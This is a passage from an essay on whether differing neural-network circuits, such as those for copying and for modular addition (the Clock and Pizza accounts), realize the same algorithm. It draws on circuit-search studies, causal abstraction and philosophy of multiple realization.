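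Whether circuits that divide work differently count as different realizations depends on how the divisions differ. Copying in language models is an example. If a text contains A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. In the standard mechanism, one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and a later head uses these marks to find the earlier passage and copy what came next. Two networks might use different heads for these jobs, so that their circuit diagrams share no components. But the heads would do the same things and connect in the same way, so the difference is little more than reordering. If one network used three heads where the other used one, that would be more like two wings having different numbers of feathers.

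The frequencies of the two addition networks are a harder case. A frequency of 2 puts 30 where a frequency of 1 would put 60, and in general a frequency of *k* puts *a* where a frequency of 1 would put *ka*. Changing one frequency therefore amounts to relabelling the numbers, and the relabelling preserves addition because 2(*a* + *b*) = 2*a* + 2*b*. No relabelling turns one network into the other, because one has four circles and the other has three. But every network that adds angles has to use some number of circles at some frequencies, so differences in the number and the frequencies look like variation within a kind. The two networks therefore probably fail the test, even though their weights and frequencies are quite different.

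A difference in nonlinear operations has a much better chance of passing. Suppose two networks both need to multiply *a* by *b*. An attention head can do something close to this directly, because it scales the information it carries by an amount that depends on the input. A neuron's weights are fixed, so it cannot do this, but a group of neurons can approximate squares, and squares are enough:

*ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²) / 4

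For 7 × 5, this gives (144 − 4)/4 = 35. Both networks compute the product, but the attention head does it by scaling and the neurons do it by squaring. These operations differ substantially, so an explanation of the attention head would not explain how the neurons multiply.

This case counts as a different realization of the same algorithm if multiplication is a single step. But "square the sum, square the difference, subtract and divide by four" is also a sequence of steps over intermediate variables, so someone could reasonably call it a different algorithm. The differences most likely to count as different realizations are therefore also the most likely to count as different algorithms, which would undermine the claim that the networks share an algorithm. Researchers have disagreed in this way about "Clock" and "Pizza", two proposed accounts of how networks do modular addition. Anyone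 who claims that the circuits differ but the algorithm is the same needs a non-circular reason to treat multiplication as a single step.

### Variety that comes from the search

The searches researchers usually use to find circuits can themselves introduce differences between them. A common automated method, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's attention heads and neuron blocks. One at a time, it replaces the signal on each connection with the signal that a corrupted input would produce there, and drops the connection if the model's output barely changes.

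Suppose that either of two connections is enough to deliver some piece of information. The search drops whichever one it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and keeps the other, which is now indispensable. Reversing the order therefore produces a different circuit from the same network. When the choice is close, a small change in the test inputs can also change which connection the search keeps.

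In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the copying task described above, using sequences of unrelated words. The words came from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training text, or from a control that mixed the bands. Only the rarity of the words changed across these five conditions. The researchers extracted a circuit for each of three separate samples per condition in each model, for a total of 75 circuits.

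Most of the variety among circuits remained even when the model, the task and the band were the same. The circuits did look specialized, since those from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands in every model, and the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger in the four larger models. But the extra overlap within a band was tiny. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of all the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands.

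The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. In models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. But the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71 per cent, and this share fell as models grew. One would expect this if larger models had more interchangeable routes and the search selected among them.

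Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections found in only one band to the part common to all five. These connections helped almost as much with the other bands as with their own, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly with one band. In a test that did not rely on the extracted circuits, the researchers also transplanted the model's internal state from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the transplanted state at least 94 per cent of the time.

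A test that finds no specialization is informative only if it can detect specialization when it exists. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while removing neuron blocks damaged the memorized answers but not copying, so the two rules relied on different parts. The same search and comparison detected the difference in all six. In the table below, "transfer" is how much the connections specific to one condition helped with the others, as a share of how much they helped with their own.

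| Setting | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, smallest Pythia model | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Copying, largest Pythia model | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Two-rule control | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

Overlap alone would have been misleading here. Two circuits for the same band in the largest Pythia model overlapped less than half as much as two circuits for the same rule in the control, although the circuits were interchangeable in use in both settings. The settings differed in transfer, which failed only in the control.

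The study covers only one family of models and varies only the rarity of words. A smaller replication, in which models had to choose between "is" and "are" to match a subject, also found broad transfer, but it omitted several of the tests. The search treats each connection as present or absent for the whole sequence, so it could miss specialization at particular positions, and it cannot detect differences between features inside a component. The control shows that the method can detect a separation built into small networks, which is easier than detecting competing mechanisms in a large language model.

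Bayat Makou and colleagues show that different circuit diagrams are weak evidence of different circuits, because the same network can produce both diagrams. They compared circuits within each model rather than between models, so their results don't show that separately trained networks have the same circuits. A comparison between two networks needs a baseline from repeated searches within each. Only differences beyond that baseline should count in favour of multiple realization, and only if they also pass Polger and Shapiro's test.

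Circuits also vary with the search method and its settings. EAP-IG, a faster alternative to ACDC, estimates the importance of every connection from gradients and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a 2025 analysis of EAP-IG's variance by Méloux and colleagues found that the scores varied a great deal across inputs and that the circuits were sensitive to the search settings. In the copying study, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of equal size had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 for the same models and task. Moving ACDC's threshold for dropping a connection up or down by one step changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three. Two research groups could therefore easily report different circuits for the same model without either making a mistake.

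### Several routes within one network

The search may not account for all of this variety. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled important attention heads in a language model, other heads increased their contribution and partly made up for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. This *self-repair* was an early sign that one network can contain several routes to the same output. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, since removing a component may do little damage even if the network normally relies on it.

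In 1993 the philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might likewise have several realizations, even within one person at one moment. In the best-known experimental case, scientists rerouted the visual nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex early in development. The ferrets could see, but not as well as normal ones, and Polger and Shapiro argue that this is not multiple realization, because the function is no longer the same. Backup heads raise the same question if they only partly restore the original function. Any difference between a backup head and the original must also be relevant to how the function is performed. If both heads attend to the same words and pass on the same information, the backup is a spare copy rather than a different realization.

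Bayat Makou and colleagues could not tell to what extent their models contained independent routes of this kind. Their results show that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job, but those circuits might be overlapping descriptions of one mechanism. Testing this would require disabling the circuits selectively to see whether each could work without the others. If networks do contain several routes, two networks trained from different seeds may have the same ones and differ only in how heavily they rely on each. One circuit-level description could then cover both networks, with the strength of each route set separately for each network.

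## What makes two networks' algorithms the same

Even if two networks' circuits differ in relevant ways, the argument holds only if their algorithms are the same, and it isn't obvious what that means. Two people can agree on every detail of how two programs work and still disagree about whether the programs use the same algorithm.

In a panel discussion published in 2001, the logician Richard Shore asked for a definition that would settle such disagreements. He wanted a precise *equivalence relation* on programs, a rule that divides programs into groups, with two programs in the same group exactly when they express the same algorithm. Two programs that compute the same function could still be in different groups. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such relation exists.

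One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid kept subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. Starting with 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. Modern textbooks usually divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder instead. This goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops there because 6 divides 12.

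Most mathematicians call both the subtraction and division versions Euclid's algorithm, although the subtraction version is slower and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out. On a very simple machine that stores the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so programs for the two versions would be identical. Whether there are two algorithms or one depends on whether division counts as a single step. The same question arose about multiplication for networks that multiply in different ways.

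### From quicksort to insertion sort

Small differences between programs can also add up. *Insertion sort* and *quicksort*, for example, both put a list in order. Insertion sort goes through the list and puts each number in its place among those already sorted. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, it builds up 5, then 2 5, then 2 5 8, then 1 2 5 8. Quicksort picks one number, say 5, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, then does the same to each side. These look like different algorithms, and quicksort is usually much faster on long lists.

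Programmers often combine quicksort and insertion sort. Quicksort stops splitting once a piece has at most M numbers, and a pass of insertion sort finishes the sorting. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the program is essentially quicksort when M is 1 and just insertion sort when M is 1,000, since it then never splits the list. Hardly anyone would say that changing M from 10 to 11, or by one anywhere else between 1 and 1,000, produces a new algorithm. But if each program in the series is the same algorithm as the next, and sameness carries over along the series, then quicksort and insertion sort are the same algorithm.

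Sameness has to carry over like this in any equivalence relation, so Blass and colleagues doubt that the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm" is one. They also argue that the notion varies with purpose. Someone running a program on a phone may care how much memory it uses, while a mathematician extending it to new objects cares mainly about the idea behind it. Gurevich and Huggins had already taken a similar view in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (1998).

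So a claim that networks share an algorithm needs a stated purpose and level of detail. In the argument about explanation, the purpose is to explain the networks' shared success. Comparing networks in pairs is not enough, because even if each of a hundred networks closely resembles the next, the first and last could be as different as quicksort and insertion sort. It is safer to write down one algorithm and test every network against it.

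### Testing a network against an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a common basis for such tests. It treats the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, which consist of variables and rules for computing some of them from others. It also needs a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition roughly as follows:

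τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after intervention *i*, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and τ is the map from network states to algorithm states. The condition must hold for every intervention in a chosen set.

Researchers usually choose *interchange interventions*, which replace an internal state with the state the network has on another input. For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by computing *s* = *a* + *b* and then adding *c*. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, *s* is 3 and the answer is 6. On the inputs 4, 5, 7, *s* is 9 and the answer is 16. If we run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but give *s* its value from the other input, the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. A network that uses this algorithm should also output 12 when we replace its internal state for *s* in the same way.

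Here are three small networks that all add correctly, each with two neurons between input and output:

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Neurons on 1, 2, 3 | Neurons on 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *a* + *b* | *c* | Sum of neurons | 3, 3 | 9, 7 |
| Mixed | *a* + *b* + 2*c* | *a* + *b* | Half the sum | 9, 3 | 23, 9 |
| Late | *a* | *b* + *c* | Sum of neurons | 1, 5 | 4, 12 |

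In the direct network, we replace the 3 in neuron 1 with 9, and the output is 12, as the algorithm predicts.

In the mixed network, replacing neuron 1 gives 13 and replacing neuron 2 gives 9, so neither works. But neuron 2 holds *a* + *b*, and half the difference between the neurons is *c*. To change *a* + *b* to 9 while keeping *c* at 3, we have to set the neurons to 15 and 9, which gives an output of 12. This network uses the algorithm too, but we have to combine its neurons to see it. Geiger and colleagues say that trained networks usually need a step like this. For example, in a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects, researchers found the algorithm's variables only after rotating the activations.

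The late network adds *b* and *c* first. Replacing neuron 1, neuron 2 or both gives 9, 13 or 16, but never 12. No change of coordinates can help, because the neurons don't determine *a* + *b*. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 both set the neurons to 1 and 5, but *a* + *b* is 3 for the first and 4 for the second.

With real networks, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

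On this definition, two networks realize the same algorithm if a single algorithm is an abstraction of both. Each network can have its own map, and their circuits can differ, as they do in the direct and mixed networks. But the condition is very weak until someone specifies the algorithm. All three networks realize the one-step algorithm "output *a* + *b* + *c*", since it has no intermediate variables to test. Sharing an algorithm is informative only if a network could succeed at the task without that algorithm's variables.

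### Rocks and untrained networks

Nothing so far restricts the map, which matters because of an argument Putnam made in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary open physical system realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof using a rock.

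The states of a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 can be mapped to those of an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. If its states in the seven successive minutes are s₁ to s₇, then A can correspond to "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". Under this map the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does, and a similar map works for any other automaton. The proof depends on joining unlike physical states with "or", a move that Putnam had dismissed as ad hoc in 1967.

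Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence. A real implementation would move to B whenever it was in A, however it got there, and would also have the right transitions for states that the automaton doesn't visit on a particular run. But he shows that, for automata without inputs, a fairly ordinary object can meet this stricter standard. It needs a "clock", a part that reliably steps through a series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, which one can assign to any parts of the automaton that the earlier series missed.

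Neural networks have inputs, and causal abstraction involves intervening on them, so one might expect it to avoid this problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, at least under interchange interventions. The proof makes five assumptions:

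- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The late network shows why assumptions like these are enough. It failed the test because its neurons had lost information about *a* + *b*. Suppose instead that neuron 1 holds *a* + 0.001*b* and that the network rounds its output to a whole number. If the inputs are small whole numbers, we can read *b* from the thousandths, subtract it from neuron 2 to get *c*, and then compute *a* + *b*. To set *a* + *b* to 9 while keeping *c* at 3, we write in the activations for inputs 4, 5 and 3, which are 4.005 and 8. The output rounds to 12, as the algorithm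 predicts. The network still adds *b* and *c* first, but it now counts as adding *a* and *b* first because the map computes *a* + *b*.

Sutter and colleagues also looked for such maps in practice. They trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For this algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of activations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, which were themselves neural networks. The nonlinear maps even reached over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights. But even with nonlinear maps, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent for another algorithm, which copies the first item forward unchanged, probably because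 the maps were still too small.

A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the task, called *indirect object identification*, a model should continue "Ann and Bob went to a café. Bob gave the menu to" with "Ann". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it, less well, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so it makes little sense to say that they use the algorithm to do it.

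Linear maps gave more believable results. Their accuracy rose roughly along with the performance of the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start, before the model had learned the task.

### Ruling out cheap maps

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can separate *a* + *b* from *c* in the mixed network but can't pick out the thousandths in the altered late network. Sutter and colleagues find this reply intuitive but can't give a principled reason for it, and some networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could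 miss such an algorithm. As of 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly.

One can also require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a nonlinear map using one set of names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

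Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this requirement. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, and we think she does it by checking each pair and then comparing the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the task with arrows. If she can't, we were wrong about how general her method is. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find variables in language models and could then predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. In a task about comparing prices, for instance, one might change the currency.

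Requiring maps to generalize seems better motivated than requiring them to be linear, because it relates to why we want to know the algorithm. If two networks succeed because they use the same algorithm, knowing it should help us predict what both will do on inputs that weren't used to identify it. A map that has memorized the right answers doesn't help with this. Linear maps may still be a sensible place to start, since they leave less room for memorizing.

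Others want to add a requirement about representation, for instance that some state of the network represents each variable in the algorithm. This may exclude less than one would hope. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for comparing pairs in which one part checks whether the first pair match, but nothing uses the result. Another part works out the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies it. The circuit never checks the second pair separately, but they match exactly when the two parts agree. Under a map based on this, the circuit counts as checking each pair and then comparing the results. It also meets three standard conditions for representing whether the first pair match, because it carries the information, uses it in the task and can get it wrong. "Use" here includes what happens under elaborate interventions that rewrite both parts at once.

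Allowing only linear maps would exclude this circuit, because whether two values agree is not a linear function of them. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit does implement the algorithm, as long as the aim is only to explain and control one precisely defined behaviour. They think stricter requirements are needed when the aim is to predict what a system will do in new situations.

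### One network, many algorithms

Even with simple maps, one network can fit many algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They counted 56 such formulas up to a certain depth. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to test every possible circuit. An unstable search therefore can't explain the variety they found, though it may explain much of the variety among language-model circuits.

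The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 interpretations, or ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that fitted the neurons' activations. Each gate corresponded to a single neuron, so elaborate maps can't explain why there were so many interpretations. The researchers also started from two of the algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them.

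As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. None of these networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

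These counts probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an intermediate variable has few cases to match. Many of the explanations also place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which is consistent with the claim that networks share an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes they are should show why.

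A more troubling result is that both algorithms fitted the same network. If a network can realize several algorithms, two networks might share one and differ in another, and then it is unclear what "their algorithm is the same" means. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough for prediction and control. That may be enough for engineering, but the argument about levels works only if the shared algorithm explains the networks' success. If incompatible algorithms fit equally well, we need some further reason to credit that success to one of them.

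### Comparing networks through their implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare networks without first identifying either one's algorithm. In the paper, an "interpretation" is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and an "implementation" is a network that it fits. Under the paper's principle, two interpretations are equivalent if and only if all their implementations are, so any network that fits one interpretation must also fit the other.

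Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so their procedure, called Congruity, uses a sample. To compare networks X and Y, it goes as follows:

1. Find components of each network that make no difference to how it does the task.
2. Alter these components to produce variants of X and variants of Y, which should keep the original interpretations.
3. Score 1 if two variants of X are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of Y, and 0 otherwise. Two networks are close if linear maps can convert the activations of each into those of the other with little error.
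4. Do the same with X and Y swapped, and repeat both comparisons for *n* rounds.
5. Add up the scores to get *s*, and calculate 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If X and Y have the same interpretation, a variant of Y should match a variant of X about as well as another variant of X does, so each comparison has about an even chance of scoring 1. In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons, so about 100 will score 1, and congruity will be about 1 − |100/100 − 1| = 1. If variants of the same network always match each other better than they match variants of the other network, all 200 comparisons score 1 and congruity is 1 − |200/100 − 1| = 0.

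Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains 1 to 10 in some order. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by seeing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of these replaces each number with a count of how many numbers in the list are smaller, and checks whether any two counts are equal. They made 100 transformers for each procedure, with different weights and between two and six layers. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate.

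Networks built from the same procedure had high congruity despite their different architectures. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between them and the other two procedures. A graded measure suits the series from quicksort to insertion sort better than a yes-or-no rule, but someone still has to decide whether 0.43 is enough to count as sharing an algorithm. The four sorting procedures share one if the algorithm is defined as "sort, then check", but not if the definition includes how to check.

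Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found different circuits for this task in the two families. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside its circuit, and measured activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families were more alike than expected, and it is unclear why.

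The result for language models is hard to interpret because models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which alone could explain why their activations are alike. The 600 smaller networks are better evidence, since their architectures varied within each procedure. But Sun and Toneva trained each group of 100 to match a single template, and separately trained networks share no such template.

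### Whether the definition is circular

Defining an algorithm by the networks that implement it sounds circular. A network counts as an implementation if an interpretation fits it, so we seem to need the interpretation before we can collect the networks. And if an algorithm were just a collection of networks, saying that two networks share it would mean only that both are in the collection. Kim raised a similar objection to the functionalist definition of pain.

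The definition is not circular, however, because Sun and Toneva separately define an interpretation as a causal model that is an abstraction of a circuit. A network belongs to the collection because it responds to interventions as this model predicts, so its members have a real similarity. The principle about implementations only determines when two such models are equivalent, much as two descriptions of a shape are equivalent if exactly the same objects fit both.

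The choice of level is more of a problem. Sun and Toneva prove that if one leaves the level of detail open, any two networks that compute the same function have equivalent interpretations, since one can describe both as a single step from input to output. They explain that in Congruity, the level depends entirely on which alterations one makes to produce the variants. If one alters only components outside the circuit, as they did with the language models, all the variants have the original circuit, so low congruity could mean that two models have different circuits for the same algorithm. If one allowed any alteration that preserved the outputs, the variants could include networks that use completely different algorithms.

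This could make the argument about levels circular. If someone chooses a level of detail because the networks look the same at that level, then finding that they share an algorithm there is no reason to prefer it.

To avoid this, one has to choose the algorithm's variables and the permitted maps before comparing the networks, for reasons that don't depend on the result. It also helps to include some networks that should fail the test. For modular addition, the test could require that a linear map recover an angle for *a* + *b* from each network's activations, and that replacing this angle change the answer as predicted, including for sums not used to find the map. A network that had only memorized its training sums should then fail. Whether two networks have the same algorithm would still depend on the chosen variables and maps, but with those fixed, the test could show that they don't.

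## Modular addition: whether networks share one algorithm

Researchers have looked harder for a shared algorithm in modular addition than in any other task, and they still disagree about whether they have found one. In 2023 one group reported that similar networks use two different algorithms, which it named the Clock and the Pizza. In 2025 another group, drawing partly on the first group's trained networks, argued that there is only one.

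### Adding angles

Both groups start from networks that place the numbers around circles in their *embeddings*, the lists of values that a network first turns its inputs into. On a clock face, the number *a* sits at 30*a* degrees. For sums modulo *p*, it sits at *wa* degrees on a circle of frequency *k*, where *w* = 360*k*/*p*.

To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, one can add their angles on a clock face. The 8 is at 240 degrees and the 6 is at 180 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees. The number at 60 degrees is 2, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12.

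A network has only the coordinates of these points, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), so it cannot add the angles directly. Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. Putting these into the identities gives (0.5, 0.87), the coordinates of 2. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

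With 113 numbers on a circle, the second-best answer scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. Networks widen this gap by adding up the scores from several circles with different frequencies. The right answer scores 1 on all of them, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle usually scores much lower on another.

Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and others later called it the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a version for all groups, a class of mathematical structures that includes modular addition. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to all of the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each sum, and it accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. When they replaced the network's scores with the fitted ones,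 the loss on new sums fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, so the part of the scores that the formula left out wasn't improving the network's performance on those sums.

This is good evidence about the network's output scores, but weaker evidence about how the network produces them. The identities require multiplying a coordinate of *a* by a coordinate of *b*, which either the attention heads or the neurons after them could do. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention heads and neurons together. Much of the later dispute is about which of them does it.

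### Averaging instead of multiplying

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 59 with its attention held constant, so that it always carried equal amounts of information from both numbers. Constant attention lets the network add the two embeddings before they reach the neurons, but not multiply them. The network still learned the task, and the researchers proposed the Pizza algorithm to explain how.

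The Pizza begins by averaging the two points. For 8 and 6 on the clock face, the average is (−0.75, −0.43). This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 210 degrees, halfway between 180 and 240. Doubling 210 gives 420, which is again 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The angle must be doubled because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, but the average of 1 and 1 is at 30 degrees. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, at 30 or 210 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 60. The points closest to each such line form two thin wedges, hence the name.

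Doubling an angle would normally take multiplication too, but absolute values are nearly enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Neurons can easily compute an absolute value, as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If the average is at (x, y), the network can calculate

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

and treat these as the coordinates of a point at twice the angle. For 8 and 6 they come to 0.32 and 0.61, which is at about 63 degrees. No other number is as close to that as 2 is.

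The disadvantage is that the average moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. The Pizza's score is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 8 and 6, which are 60 degrees apart, the factor is cos 30°, or 0.87. For 1 and 7, which are 180 degrees apart, it is cos 90°, or 0. The averages of 1 and 7, of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9 are all exactly at the centre, though the pairs have different sums, so a network with only this circle cannot tell them apart. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite in the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

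### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared the constant-attention network with an ordinary transformer, whose attention could vary with the input. They kept one circle of the constant-attention network at a time and checked its scores against both formulas. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 75 per cent. Three other measurements separated the two networks:

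| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

*Gradient symmetry* measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. If the score depends only on the average of the two embeddings, changing either one has the same effect, so the symmetry should be nearly perfect. In the Clock, the effect of changing *a*'s embedding depends on *b*'s, and the two responses generally differ. *Distance irrelevance* is low when the score of the right answer depends mostly on the distance between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza's extra factor implies.

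These results show fairly clearly that the constant-attention network did not use the Clock algorithm. The evidence that the ordinary network did use it is less direct. Its gradients were asymmetric, and when the researchers kept only one of its circles, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the two numbers. But the score for the right answer varied with the sum, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues guessed that the last step of the Clock works imperfectly when the other circles are missing.

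They then trained many networks between these two extremes by mixing constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with little learned attention behaved like Pizzas and those with a lot behaved like Clocks, and the change between the two was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more learned attention to become Clocks, possibly because widening a network gives its linear layers more capacity while each attention weight remains a single number. Some networks fell in the middle, perhaps because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

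This comparison left out most of the networks the researchers trained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The other networks arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left them for later study. Their test for circles required each of the four largest components of the embedding to be close to a wave of a single frequency, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one component could fail the test and still use circles. Even so, the division into Clocks and Pizzas describes only about a third of the one-layer networks, and it may not be a complete list of the ways in which networks add.

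### Imperfect copies in parallel

The constant-attention network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle, compared with 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with six. Each circle is an imperfect copy of the Pizza algorithm and fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on that circle. Circles with different frequencies have different opposite pairs, so the pairs that one copy handles badly are usually handled well by another.

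Three of the six circles seemed mainly to compensate for the other three. Each had twice the frequency of its partner. On a clock face, doubling the frequency puts both 1 and 7 at 60 degrees, so their average is as far from the centre as it can be. This is directly opposite the answer, 8, which is at 240 degrees on the original circle, so the network subtracts the extra circle's contribution instead of adding it. On their own, the three extra circles gave an accuracy of only 16.7 per cent, and Zhong and colleagues suspected that they were left over from an earlier stage of training, when they had mattered more.

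The copies differ in frequency, which is probably too small a difference to make them different realizations of addition. But an explanation of the network's success still has to include the fact that there are several copies and that they fail on different pairs. "It averages the embeddings and doubles the angle" describes each copy, but it does not explain why the network gets nearly opposite pairs right.

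McCracken and colleagues take a similar view. They criticize earlier researchers for using "algorithm" to mean the procedure at a single frequency, and they define a network's algorithm as the whole network's strategy. Under that definition, two networks could use different procedures at individual frequencies and still share an algorithm.

### Cosets and remainders

Their proposal begins with a simple formula for the value that enters a neuron before its nonlinear step:

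cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

Here *s* and *t* are constants that differ from neuron to neuron. The neuron responds most strongly when *a* is near *s* and *b* is near *t*, and its output weights favour answers near *s* + *t*. On a clock face, a neuron with *s* = 8 and *t* = 6 responds most to 8 and 6 and favours the answer 2. It also responds quite strongly to 9 and 7, for which 2 is wrong. But other neurons have different constants, and the errors tend to cancel across neurons.

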